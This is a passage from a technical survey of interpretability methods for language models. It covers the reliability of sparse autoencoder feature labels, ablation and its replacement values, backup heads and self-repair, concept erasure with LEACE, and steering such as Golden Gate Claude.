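| Random directions | 33 | 82% | 18% |
| Random sentences | 29 | 14% | 38% |

The patterns in the top sentences were therefore mostly real, but they changed with the corpus, and each neuron had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across the four corpora. The row for random directions is the strongest evidence against labels based on top examples. The top sentences for a random direction looked as meaningful as a neuron's, though there is no reason to think that a random direction stands for a concept.

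Bolukbasi and colleagues give three causes. The first is that each corpus covers a narrow range of language. A linear classifier could use BERT's vectors to identify with high accuracy which corpus a sentence came from, so the corpora occupy different regions of the vector space. The most extreme sentences in a given direction therefore come from a different region for each corpus.

This explains why the patterns change, but not why they exist. The proposed explanation for that is local coherence: BERT places similar sentences close together, so the sentences furthest along almost any direction tend to be near neighbours, which share a topic. The distances between these top sentences were more like those between nearest neighbours in directions where annotators had found a pattern than in directions where they had found none. The third cause is human error. Some annotators found about 0.5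 patterns per direction, while one found 1.6.

The most unusual 1% of sentences in the Quora dataset also accounted for 48% of its top activations, and one question about a Snoop Dogg lyric was among the top sentences for 56 neurons. But the illusion persisted when the researchers removed the most unusual 10% of sentences.

BERT does have some directions whose meaning is stable across datasets. The researchers sorted sentences into five bands by a neuron's activation and checked whether a word became steadily more or less common from band to band. In any single corpus, this held for roughly a quarter of neuron–word pairs, against 1.7% expected by chance. It held in all four corpora for only 1.9% of pairs, still far more than chance would produce, so most of the relationships found in one corpus would not hold in all three others.

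The study is small and concerns dense neurons, which are almost never exactly zero. SAE latents are zero on most text and could well have more stable meanings. The result is therefore a reason to test their labels on several corpora, but not evidence that the labels are wrong.

### Why the strongest examples mislead

Labelling a feature from its top examples samples a tiny and unusual part of its activity. Puri and colleagues labelled each feature from 15 of the 1,000 passages that activated it most strongly, and those 1,000 were the top 0.001% of the dataset. In the artificial example above, precision was 82% in the top readings but 3% over all readings above 0.5. The Golden Gate Bridge feature has the same kind of gap between its strongest and typical activations.

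Labels score lower when tested on more typical text. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) rescored its labels using only random text fragments, instead of a mixture of random and most strongly activating ones. The scores fell significantly, although SAE latents still beat the alternatives. Paulo and colleagues tested their labels on ten examples from each tenth of a latent's activation range. The labels missed more of the examples as activation weakened, and labels written from the most strongly activating examples declined fastest.

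Weak activations contribute less to the model's computation, and removing them generally does less damage than removing strong ones, so one could weight each firing by its strength. Suppose a feature fires on 50 tokens about the bridge at an average strength of 10, and on 950 other tokens at an average strength of 0.5. Only 5% of its firings concern the bridge, but these account for 51% of its total activation. The other 49% is too much to ignore, since later layers receive it and may use it.

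A stronger defence is that a weak activation may be one part of a meaningful combination of latents. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* gives an example from bird images. A latent that activates for "yellow head", "yellow crown" and "yellow throat" could represent "yellow", with other latents representing the body part, even though it may look polysemantic. Similarly, a text about Tower Bridge might weakly activate the Golden Gate Bridge feature because both are famous bridges, while a latent for London distinguishes the two.

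This defence can be tested. If weak firings are parts of combinations, they should occur on related concepts, and the labels of the other active latents should help to predict them. If they are interference, they should be scattered over text with no obvious connection to the label. The Golden Gate Bridge feature fires weakly on other bridges and landmarks, which fits the first explanation better. But even if this defence of the feature is right, the label is too narrow, because a latent that contributes "famous bridge" to many texts needs a broader description than "Golden Gate Bridge".

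### Do SAE latents have clearer meanings?

On average, SAE latents are less polysemantic than neurons. In *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026) compared the two on five datasets with known classes, such as four parts of speech or four news topics. For each class, they listed the 80 units with the highest average activation. For parts of speech, about 38% of the listed neurons in Gemma 2 2B appeared on all four lists, compared with 18% of the listed latents in an SAE of width 16K.

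A shared unit might still respond differently to each class, so they also compared the full distributions of its activations. If $f_1,\dots,f_k$ are the distributions for *k* classes, $M$ is their average and $H$ is entropy (a measure of spread), the separability score is

$$D = \sqrt{\frac{H(M)-\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i} H(f_i)}{\log_2 k}}$$

The score is 0 if a unit's activations have the same distribution for every class and 1 if the distributions do not overlap. On news topics, the average was 0.37 for neurons, 0.65 for the 16K SAE and 0.71 for a 65K SAE. The gain was smaller on a dataset of emotions, from 0.32 for neurons to 0.43 for the 16K SAE and 0.45 for the 65K SAE.

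Part of the gain may come from sparsity alone. Fereidouni and colleagues give a unit the maximum score if it responds to only one class, and a latent that fires on very few inputs is more likely to meet that condition by chance. A latent with a high score can also have a misleading label. For example, a latent with activations around 20 on sports stories and 60 on business stories separates the two topics perfectly, but it fires on both. The label "business" would be right only if activations below some threshold between 20 and 60 were ignored.

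The opposite problem is a label that fits several latents. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, examined labels that experts wrote by hand for 722 latents from Gemma 2 2B and Pythia 70M. There were only 235 different labels, and 82.1% of the latents shared theirs with at least one other. The most common label, "plural nouns", belonged to 101 latents. The annotators' notes show that some of these latents were narrower than the label, for example firing mainly in algebraic or scientific contexts.

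A shared label of this kind makes a latent's silence harder to interpret, because a latent that fires only on plural nouns in algebra will be silent on most plural nouns. The 82.1% figure is probably too high for a typical dictionary, because many of the latents came from the same conceptual area, and latents for plural nouns in different layers unsurprisingly have the same label. McCann also did not rescore any labels, so the analysis measures how often labels coincide, not how badly they predict activations.

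### Labels on other corpora and in other languages

Van der Ben and colleagues tested SAE labels on four corpora: two collections of general web text (the Pile and C4), Wikipedia, and code from GitHub. Unlike the patterns in BERT, the wording of the labels stayed similar across corpora. Average scores barely changed, but the scores of individual latents did. The ten latents with the best simulation scores on the Pile overlapped with the ten best on C4 less than would be expected by chance. This is probably due to noise in which examples the researchers drew. Some latents may specialise in code or encyclopaedic prose, but that cannot explain a difference between two sets of general web text. Neither a similar label nor a stable average is therefore good evidence that a particular latent's label will hold on new text.

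Translation is a cleaner test because it changes the text while keeping the meaning. In *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, Karne (2026) used 300 sentences in English, Russian and Serbian. Serbian is useful because people write it in both Latin and Cyrillic letters, and a program can convert one into the other without changing a word. Karne selected SAE latents in Gemma 3 27B that fired on both an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase, and whose published labels described content rather than grammar or language. The table shows how often these latents did not fire on other versions of the same sentence at the deepest layer tested.

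| Version of the sentence | Latent silent |
|---|---|
| English paraphrase | 7.3% |
| Russian translation | 15.4% |
| Serbian, Latin script | 25.6% |
| Serbian, Cyrillic script | 34.6% |

If false positives are rare, an inactive feature is strong evidence that the concept is absent when the miss rate is 7.3%, but weak evidence when it is 34.6%. The feature's label is the same in both cases, so readers can't tell from the label how strong the evidence is.

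The test's design partly explains the gap between English and Serbian, since a latent had to fire on English and Russian text to be included. This problem does not affect the gap between the two Serbian scripts, which grew from almost nothing at layer 16 to a 35% higher miss rate for Cyrillic at layer 53. That growth is consistent with Cyrillic Serbian being rarer in web text. The test read the latents only at the last token of each sentence, so some latents counted as not firing may have fired earlier in the sentence. Another latent may also have represented the same meaning.

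### Good scores from random networks

Bolukbasi and colleagues found clear patterns along random directions in a trained model. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) randomised the model itself. They trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. They then had Llama 3.1 70B label 100 latents from each SAE and scored the labels by fuzzing. As a control, they fed a trained model fresh random noise in place of each token, so the same word never had the same vector twice.

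The control scored near chance, but the random models scored about as well as the trained ones in many settings, especially at the larger sizes. This can happen because a random network scrambles its input in a consistent way for each token, so "Tuesday" still produces a recognisable vector. An SAE can learn a latent for that vector, and "the word Tuesday" is then an accurate label.

Heap and colleagues found that latents in the random models tended to fire on one or a few tokens at every depth. In the trained models, latent activity was spread over more tokens in later layers, as one would expect if those latents responded to more abstract concepts. The label scores did not reflect this difference.

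The result therefore suggests that even if a label predicts when a latent fires, the model may not have learned the concept. The label can still be a good description of the text. If a "Tuesday" latent in a random network doesn't fire, that could even be strong evidence that the word is absent, though it wouldn't show anything about what training had taught the model. The result also doesn't show that SAEs on trained models find nothing more than SAEs on random ones, and the paper explicitly declines to claim this. *Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) similarly argues that a label that predicts activations on new text is evidence of an association, but doesn't confirm that the feature has any causal role.

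Noise probably isn't the only reason fuzzing failed to distinguish the models. Van der Ben and colleagues found fuzzing unreliable under every variation they tried, but it did separate the control from the rest, and detection, a more stable score, gave similar results.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* kept the trained model and randomised parts of the SAE instead. In one version, each decoder vector had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. The labels for this SAE's latents predicted with 88% accuracy whether a latent fired, compared with 90% for a normal SAE. However, this limit leaves the decoder a lot of room to learn. A vector can satisfy it and have a cosine of 0.6 with some meaningful direction, whereas two random vectors in this model's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. The encoder was also free to learn, and when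 the researchers froze it at random values, only about 30% of latents had labels that were more than 70% accurate. Training evidently matters for interpretability, but an average accuracy near 90% is not enough to show that an SAE has found the model's own concepts.

### Testing a label before relying on it

To test for these problems, a researcher should first relabel the feature on a second corpus, preferably one that resembles the text on which the feature will be used, without looking at the original label. Comparing the wording of the two labels is not enough, so the researcher should use each label to predict the feature's activations on the other corpus, and repeat this with several random draws of examples.

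The examples should also cover the feature's whole range of activation, as they do in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026). There, the labelling model receives up to ten top examples and five from each quarter of the nonzero activations. A different language model then tests the label on separate articles, with up to 50 activating examples from across the same quarters. Reporting precision for each quarter would show at what activation level the label starts to fail.

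Finally, the test needs near-miss negatives, which are texts that resemble the feature's examples but don't activate it. Randomly chosen inactive passages seldom include any. If a latent labelled "dogs" fires only on golden retrievers, a passage about poodles would show that the label is too broad. The same protocol finds such passages by taking up to 50 on which the feature is inactive but another feature with a similar decoder vector fires. McCann proposes choosing the other feature by how often it fires on the same text as the first, then testing whether the label can be used to tell the two features' texts apart. A label that fits both equally well would score about 0.5, which is chance. Lamsiyah and colleagues reserve their strongest grade of evidence for descriptions that hold up against hard negatives and distinguish a feature from similar ones.

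Neither way of choosing near misses is likely to find an absorbing latent, because such a latent can point in a very different direction from the general one, as the latent for "short" did, and the two seldom fire together. Some near misses should therefore come from labelled examples of the concept, chosen without reference to any latent.

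## Ablation as a test of whether behaviour depends on a feature

A feature's label can predict its activations on new text even if the model never uses the feature. To test whether a behaviour depends on a feature, researchers ablate the feature, which means removing its contribution while the model is running, and measure what changes. A large change is good evidence that the behaviour depended on the feature for the inputs tested. Seeing no change is weaker evidence that the behaviour doesn't depend on the feature than it seems. If the feature was already inactive on an input, ablation removes nothing and so doesn't test dependence there.

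### How an ablation works

Much of the research on ablation uses one small task. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied how GPT-2 small finishes a sentence in which Mary and John go to a store and John then gives a drink to someone. The right answer is "Mary", and the model prefers the right name to the wrong one 99.3% of the time. Their experiments ablate attention heads, the units within an attention block that each move information between tokens separately. The steps are the same for any component:

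1. Choose the inputs and a metric. Wang and colleagues generated sentences from 15 templates and measured the logit difference, which is the logit for the right name minus the logit for the other name. Its average was 3.56.
2. Run the model normally and record the metric.
3. Run the model again on the same inputs, replacing the component's activation with an uninformative value. Let all later layers recompute.
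4. Compare the two results.
5. Repeat with controls, such as a change of the same size in an unrelated direction, and measure tasks that should not be affected.

The choice of metric can change the conclusion. In *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024), Heimersheim and Nanda recommend the logit difference because it is unaffected by components that raise the logits of both candidate answers equally, and it captures partial effects. Accuracy changes only when the answer flips, so it can miss a component that contributes a lot but doesn't decide the answer. But the logit difference can also shift because an edit has damaged the model in general, so it helps to check the two logits separately.

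Ablation experiments need controls because any sufficiently large change will disrupt a model. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) compares each ablation of a block in an image model with a change of the same size, at the same position, that is unrelated to what the block computed. If both do equal harm, the ablation shows only that the model is sensitive to disturbance at that position.

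### What to put in the feature's place

Replacing an activation can worsen a model's performance in two ways, which Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, call deletion and spoofing. Deletion removes information that the model needed, and spoofing inserts misleading information. Suppose a researcher replaces a head's output on the sentence about Mary with its output on a sentence about Alice. The model loses the information about "Mary" and also receives misleading information that favours "Alice". Only the effect of losing "Mary" shows how much the model relied on the head.

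Li and Janson compared several replacement values on the attention heads and MLP blocks of GPT-2 small, using the same name task. Their proposal, optimal ablation, replaces the activation with whichever constant does the least harm on average. For the median component, the last column of the table shows the harm from optimal ablation as a percentage of the harm from each method.

| Method | Replacement value | What it assumes | Optimal ablation's harm, relative to this method |
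|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | Later layers treat zero as "no information" | 11% |
| Mean | The average over a reference set | The average is neutral, and the concept varies within the set | 33% |
| Resample | The value on a random other input | The other input's information does little harm | 18% |
| Counterfactual | The value on a matched input without the relevant information | The two inputs differ only in that information | 89% |
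| Optimal | The constant that does the least harm | No constant can do the component's job | 100% |

Optimal ablation replaces a component with the same value on every input, so the value carries no information about any particular input. If another uninformative replacement harms performance more, the extra harm must come from spoofing. By this measure, most of the apparent importance of a typical component under zero, mean or resample ablation came from spoofing.

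Zero can be a particularly bad choice. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, studied neurons whose activations differ between true statements and matching false ones. They measure an intervention by how much of the normal signal it leaves:

$$\lambda = \frac{2(m - v)}{\Delta}$$

Here *v* is the replacement value, *m* is the midpoint of the neuron's values on the two statements, and $\Delta$ is its value on the other statement minus its value on the current one. $\lambda$ is 1 if the signal is intact, 0 if it is gone and −1 if it is fully reversed. Suppose a neuron has the value 5 on a true statement and 3 on the false one. Setting it to zero on the true statement gives $\lambda = 2(4-0)/(-2) = -4$, so the ablation inserts the signal for a false statement at four times its normal strength. On the false statement, $\lambda = 4$, so the ablation makes the signal that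 the researcher meant to remove four times as strong.

Mean and optimal ablation fail in a different way if the concept is present in every input. If a feature has an activation of about 8 on every text in the set, both methods replace it with something close to 8 and find no effect. Wang and colleagues avoided this by averaging over sentences with three unrelated names, because an average over the original sentences would have preserved the information that one name appears twice. Optimal ablation needs the same care and also a fitting step. For this step, *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, starts from the mean, adjusts it by gradient descent, and keeps the version that does best on separate validation data.

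Others prefer to replace activations with values from real inputs. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) cites the argument that replacing them with zeros or means can take a model too far from activations that could occur. This worry is less serious for zeroing a single SAE latent, because a latent is zero on most text anyway. But a zero on a "bridge" latent may still be very unusual in a passage where all the active latents concern bridges.

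### Removing a latent without removing the reconstruction error

An SAE latent is not a part of the original model, so removing one requires an extra step. Write the model's activation vector as $\mathbf{h}$, the latent activations as $\mathbf{z}$, the matrix of decoder vectors as $D$, the decoder's offset as $\mathbf{b}$ and the reconstruction error as $\mathbf{e}$. Then

$$\mathbf{h} = \mathbf{b} + D\mathbf{z} + \mathbf{e}$$

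To change the latents from $\mathbf{z}$ to $\mathbf{z}'$, Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend an edit that keeps the error:

$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{b} + D\mathbf{z}' + \mathbf{e} = \mathbf{h} + D(\mathbf{z}' - \mathbf{z})$$

Setting a single latent *i* to zero simplifies this to $\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} - z_i\mathbf{d}_i$, where $\mathbf{d}_i$ is the latent's decoder vector. The edit subtracts only that latent's contribution.

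Passing the edited reconstruction $\mathbf{b} + D\mathbf{z}'$ to the rest of the model instead would also delete the error $\mathbf{e}$, which accounted for up to 35% of the variance in the SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet. Suppose the logit difference is 3.0 in the unmodified model, 2.2 with the unedited reconstruction, and 2.1 with the reconstruction minus one latent. Comparing 2.1 with 3.0 gives an effect of 0.9, but 0.8 of that comes from deleting the error.

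Comparing 2.1 with 2.2 is better, but it measures the latent's effect in a model that has already lost part of its information. If the error contained a second copy of the concept, the model may now depend on the latent much more than usual. The latent could also look less important than it is if later layers only use it in combination with something in the error.

Even with the error kept, $\mathbf{h}'$ may not resemble any activation the model would produce by itself. A researcher can check for this by subtracting a random vector of the same length as $z_i\mathbf{d}_i$, or by setting the latent to a value it takes on a similar text.

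### Ablating a silent feature changes nothing

If latent *i* is silent, then $z_i = 0$ and the formula gives $\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h}$. The second run is therefore identical to the first, even if the text is about the concept and the model's answer depends on it.

The invented feature from earlier fires on 2,850 of the 10,000 passages that contain its concept. Suppose setting it to zero lowers the logit difference by 2 on every passage where it fires. A researcher who tests only those passages will report an effect of 2. The result would be the same if the feature fired on all 10,000 passages and had the same effect on each. Ablation on a feature's active inputs therefore cannot distinguish a recall of 28.5% from a recall of 100%. Averaging over all 10,000 passages would give 0.57, but a reader given only that average could not tell whether the feature had a large effect on some passages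 or a modest effect on all of them.

The lack of an effect on the other 7,150 passages also does not show that the model ignores the concept there, because the arithmetic would give the same result even if the model relied on the concept in all of them.

Unlike zero ablation, mean and resample ablation can switch on an inactive feature by replacing its zero activation with a positive number. This may be useful, for example if the model's behaviour depends on the feature being inactive, but it tests the effect of adding the feature rather than removing it.

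For the missed passages, a researcher has to find what carries the concept when the feature is inactive. One could start by replacing the whole activation vector with the vector from a matched text that lacks the concept. If the model's answer changes as it would for that text, the relevant information passes through this point in the network. The researcher can then narrow down where it is by ablating the other active latents and then the reconstruction error. This is how Chanin and colleagues found that latent 1085 supplied the first letter of "short". If no single removal has an effect but replacing the whole vector does, several parts of the vector probably carry the same information, and the researcher has to remove them together.

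### Backup heads and self-repair

Removing a component can also have little effect even though the model was using it. Wang and colleagues identified three "name mover" heads in GPT-2 small that copy the correct name to the output. When they ablated all three at once, the logit difference fell by only 5% because other heads took over the copying. The researchers called the eight most influential of these "backup name movers".

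This makes it hard to know when an explanation is complete. When Wang and colleagues ablated all but the 26 heads they had identified, the model kept 87% of its logit difference. They then removed the same heads from both this circuit and the full model, searching for the sets of heads whose removal made the two differ most. The largest gap was 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. So the circuit matched the intact model fairly well, but could match it badly once some heads were removed from both.

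Wang and colleagues guessed that the backups came from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found similar behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter model trained without dropout, so dropout cannot be the whole explanation. They ablated each layer in turn on 1,209 factual prompts. When they removed an attention layer, a later attention layer often contributed more to the answer. Late MLP layers, which normally lower the logit of the model's leading answer, also lowered it less. In the middle layers, these changes together offset about 70% of the drop in the answer's logit.

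Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, extended the result to single heads and ordinary text. They compare the change in the correct token's logit with the change in the head's direct effect, which is the amount that the head's own output adds to that logit:

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{direct effect}$$

If a head adds 0.5 to the logit, and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Across several families of models, Rushing and Nanda found self-repair after removing many of the heads in later layers. It was usually incomplete and varied greatly from token to token, and sometimes the model did better without the head.

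Possibly 30% of the recovery after a head is ablated came from normalisation, the step that rescales the residual stream before the model computes its output. Removing a head's contribution tends to shorten the residual stream vector, so the rescaling amplifies what is left. This doesn't require any other component to change its output.

More recent work disagrees about how the rest comes about. Ahmad and colleagues argue that much of what looks like repair is already there before the ablation. In each of four models, they found one or two neurons that carried just over half of the model's judgement of whether a statement is true. They then varied the strength of that signal and measured how much other directions in the network contributed to the judgement. For direction *r*, the contribution was close to a straight line:

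$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r\lambda$$

As before, $\lambda$ is the fraction of the main signal that remains. A direction with a negative slope $\gamma_r$ is a counterweight. For example, if $\text{own}_r$ is 0 and $\gamma_r$ is −0.5, the direction subtracts 0.5 from the judgement in the intact model and nothing once the main signal is removed. If the main signal adds 2, removing it lowers the judgement by only 1.5, even though no component has switched on.

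Of the 81 directions that the main neurons could influence, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights. Lines fitted at three strengths predicted the contributions at two intermediate strengths reasonably well. Normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the change examined, perhaps because reversing a signal, unlike deleting it, need not shorten the activation vector. The evidence comes from one true-or-false task and from directions chosen because they promote or suppress words about truth, so the proportion of counterweights may differ elsewhere.

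*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) instead describes backups as dormant. It proves that a perfectly dormant backup can look identical to an irrelevant component in every measurement of a single unit in the intact model. Its method therefore measures each head's ablation effect twice, once with the main heads present and once with them removed, and ranks heads by the increase. On the name task, a known backup ranked above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. When the researchers removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, the figure fell to about 40%, so the result depended on which heads were missing and not just on the damage.

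When a head is removed from a model, other heads may compensate both by contributing more and by opposing less. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) removes ten retrieval heads from Pythia-410M, one at a time, and reports that the net contribution of backup heads rises while the heads that suppress copying lose almost all of their opposing effect. Either change makes the measured effect of an ablation understate the removed component's contribution.

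If removing a feature does not change a behaviour, the feature was not necessary for that behaviour under that test, but the model may still have been using it if other components compensated for its removal. Heimersheim and Nanda are fairly optimistic about detecting such cases, because a component that is 70% compensated still shows 30% of its effect. That effect is easier to detect for a head that adds several logits than for a feature that adds 0.1, where the remaining 0.03 could easily be lost in noise. Most of the evidence on compensation also concerns heads and whole layers, so it is less clear how much SAE latents compensate for one another. Absorption and splitting give some reason to expect that they do, since both leave several latents carrying the same concept. Ablating the candidate latents together as well as separately would help test for this.

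### Removing a signal and restoring it

Ablation has a counterpart in which the researcher starts with a model that fails and restores one component. Both are forms of activation patching, which copies an activation from one run of the model into another. To find what lets a model complete "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome", a researcher could save the activations on "The Louvre is in", run the Colosseum prompt, and overwrite one layer's output with the saved one. If the model now favours "Paris", that layer carries information about the landmark. The experiment cannot locate components that handle information the two prompts share, such as the fact that the answer is a place, because the patch leaves that information unchanged.

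In Heimersheim and Nanda's terms, noising copies an activation from a corrupted run into a normal one, which tests whether a component is necessary to keep the behaviour. Denoising copies an activation from a normal run into a corrupted one, which tests whether the component is sufficient to restore the behaviour.

The two can lead to opposite conclusions about the same component. Suppose a third component produces the behaviour from two signals, A and B. It might need both (an AND gate) or either one (an OR gate). In the table, 1 means that a signal is present or that the behaviour occurs.

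| Experiment | A | B | Behaviour if A AND B | Behaviour if A OR B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal run | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Remove A | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Remove B | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Remove both | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Corrupted run | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Restore A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Restore B | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

With an AND gate, removing either signal stops the behaviour, and restoring just one doesn't bring it back. With an OR gate, the behaviour survives the loss of either signal, and restoring one is enough to bring it back. The rows "Remove B" and "Restore A" describe the same state of the network, and they lead to different conclusions only because the researcher compares the first with a normal run and the second with a corrupted run.

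The name movers and their backup heads resemble an OR gate, which is why ablating only the name movers has so little effect. A general latent and a more specific one may work the same way. If a "deception" latent and a "lies about medical records" latent both fire on a passage, and later layers respond to either, ablating them one at a time would suggest that the model's behaviour depends on neither.

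Restoring a component's output may not restore the model's answer, even when the component helps produce that answer. Heimersheim and Nanda show this with an invented circuit in which an attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron combines the two words and predicts "Prize". If the corrupted prompt consists of random words, restoring the head's output is not enough, because "Peace" is still missing. Restoring the neuron's output is enough, because its saved value already reflects both words. Patching, like steering, can also change an answer through a route that the model does not normally use.

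### Selective units and labelled neurons

It is natural to assume that a unit with a clear meaning is also an important one. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, tested this on image classifiers. They measured how selective each unit was by comparing its average activation on its preferred class, $\mu_{\max}$, with its average on all the other classes, $\mu_{-\max}$:

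$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{-\max}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{-\max}}$$

A unit's selectivity score is 1 if it responds only to its preferred class and 0 if it responds equally to every class. In ablation experiments, this score poorly predicted how much accuracy a network lost when a unit was removed. A neuron that responds almost exclusively to cats is easy to label, but the network might recognise cats just as well without it.

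McGrath and colleagues advise caution about such results, because a network may compensate for the loss of an important unit, and more important components may even be the most likely to have backups. A real effect can also barely change overall accuracy. If a unit matters for only one of 1,000 equally common classes, removing it can lower overall accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points, even if the network misclassifies every image in that class. The result is therefore better evidence that a selective unit isn't necessarily important than that selective units are useless.

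Besides measuring recall and precision, Huang and colleagues tested GPT-4's labels for neurons in GPT-2 XL as causal claims. If the model uses a neuron labelled "years" to handle years, then intervening on that neuron should change how the model handles them. They found little to no such effect, even for the labels that GPT-4 scored most confidently. This result would be expected if many neurons jointly represent each concept. It is evidence against treating these labels as explanations of the model's behaviour, but it does not show that the neurons contribute nothing, since one neuron's effect could be small or other neurons could compensate for it.

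A successful ablation also supports only a limited claim. Suppose that removing a feature makes a model stop refusing harmful requests. By the standards Joshi and colleagues propose, this supports the claim that intervening on the feature changes whether the model refuses under the tested conditions. It does not establish that the feature is the model's refusal mechanism, or that removing it would have the same effect on a new kind of jailbreak.

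### Removing the whole concept

All the tests so far start from a particular component. A stronger test removes everything in the activations that indicates the concept, which works even when no labelled feature is firing. For example, the "starts with S" latent does not fire on the word "short", so ablating it has no effect. But a researcher can subtract the "starts with S" direction from the residual stream and check whether the model can still identify the first letter.

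Amnesic probing, which Elazar and colleagues applied to BERT, removes a concept using a series of linear probes. The researcher trains a probe for the concept, removes the direction it uses from every activation, and repeats this until no linear probe does better than guessing. The researcher then runs the rest of the model on the altered activations. As a control, Elazar and colleagues removed the same number of random directions, since deleting many directions can hurt a model whatever they represent.

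Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, replace these rounds with a single formula. A linear probe can exploit any difference between the average activation when the concept is present and the average when it is absent. Let $\boldsymbol{\delta}$ be this difference, $\boldsymbol{\mu}$ the overall average and $\Sigma$ the covariance matrix of the activations. For a concept that is either present or absent, the edit is

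$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} - \boldsymbol{\delta}\,\frac{\boldsymbol{\delta}^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(\mathbf{h}-\boldsymbol{\mu})}{\boldsymbol{\delta}^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\boldsymbol{\delta}}$$

The fraction estimates how much of the concept's signal is present in $\mathbf{h}$. Its averages over texts with and without the concept differ by exactly 1, so the edit removes exactly $\boldsymbol{\delta}$ from the difference between the two groups' average activations, which makes those averages equal. Linear probes trained on the edited activations can then do no better than a constant guess. Among linear edits with this property, LEACE changes the activations least, measured by squared distance.

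The edit acts on the whole vector, so it does not matter whether the signal was in a labelled latent, an absorbing latent or the reconstruction error. It also removes every linearly readable copy of the concept within that vector, so one latent cannot stand in for another. If the model's behaviour stays the same after such an edit, that is much better evidence that the behaviour does not depend on the concept than when ablating a single feature fails to change it.

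But later layers are nonlinear, so they may recover a concept that no linear probe can find. Suppose activations along some direction are +1 or −1, equally often, when a concept is present, and 0 when it is absent. Both groups average 0, so LEACE removes nothing, but a small MLP could separate them. Training a nonlinear classifier on the edited activations helps check whether the concept is still recoverable.

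The model may also have a copy of the concept elsewhere. In Gemma 2 2B, for example, attention copies a word's first letter to the position of the answer. A thorough test therefore erases the concept at every relevant token and layer, but this increases the risk of damaging the model more generally.

Erasure can also remove too much. If most of the deceptive texts used to fit the edit are also hostile, $\boldsymbol{\delta}$ will contain some of the direction for hostility. A change in behaviour might then be due to the loss of either concept. Fitting the edit on texts that vary one concept while holding the other fixed would reduce this problem, and so would measuring whether the model can still recognise hostility after the edit.

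Finally, the guarantee covers only the distribution of examples used to fit the edit. The edit may miss a kind of deception that is absent from the labelled examples, just as a chosen group of latents may.

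## Steering as a test of whether a feature can produce behaviour

Steering can test a feature on inputs where it is inactive, which ablation cannot do because there is nothing to remove. The researcher switches the feature on, or makes it stronger, and checks whether the output changes as the label predicts. If it does, the feature's direction can produce the behaviour. This doesn't establish that the model normally produces the behaviour this way, or that the feature is active whenever the concept is present.

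### Adding a direction and clamping a latent

The simplest method adds the feature's direction to the activation vector $\mathbf{h}$ at one layer, usually at every token:

$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} + \alpha\, m\, \mathbf{d}$$

Here $\mathbf{d}$ is the latent's decoder vector, scaled to length 1, $m$ is the latent's maximum activation on a large body of text, and $\alpha$ is the steering factor. With $\alpha = 1$, the edit adds as much of the direction as the latent contributes at its maximum activation.

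The other method, clamping, fixes the latent's activation at a chosen value *c*. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, keep the reconstruction error, as in the ablation edit above. If the latent's own activation was *z*, this gives

$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} + (c - z)\,\mathbf{d}$$

Clamping a latent to 20 shifts the activation by 20 where the latent was at 0 and by 12 where it was at 8, whereas addition shifts the activation by the same amount in both cases. Clamping a latent to zero is called zero ablation.

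Where the latent does not fire, *z* is zero, so the edit depends only on *c* and $\mathbf{d}$, and not on the encoder, which determines when the latent fires. Two latents with the same decoder vector would have identical effects on such text even if one had a recall of 100% and the other 10%. For example, a "starts with S" latent affected by absorption could steer perfectly even if it never fired on "short".

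The result of a steering test depends heavily on the steering strength. In *AxBench*, a benchmark for steering and concept detection, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) tried 14 steering factors for each concept. They chose the best factor on half of the prompts and scored it on the other half, so that a lucky choice would not inflate the result. Under every method, the steered models followed instructions less well as the factor increased. When steering was applied in earlier layers, the target concept also became less present in the output beyond a certain strength.

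Features also differ in how strongly they must be steered to change behaviour. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) argues that this depends partly on how crowded a feature's direction is, and gives an example in which a feature with many close neighbours triggers refusals at a much lower strength than an isolated one. If two decoder vectors have a cosine of 0.6, adding 10 units along one also adds 6 along the other. A crowded feature may therefore be easy to steer with because the edit also strengthens its neighbours. If so, the concept named by its label explains only part of the resulting behaviour.

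### Golden Gate Claude

Templeton and colleagues clamped a latent for the Golden Gate Bridge to ten times its maximum activation, and the model, which became known as Golden Gate Claude, described itself as the bridge. General damage to the model would be unlikely to produce coherent statements about one bridge, so the result is good evidence that the latent's direction can push the output towards that concept.

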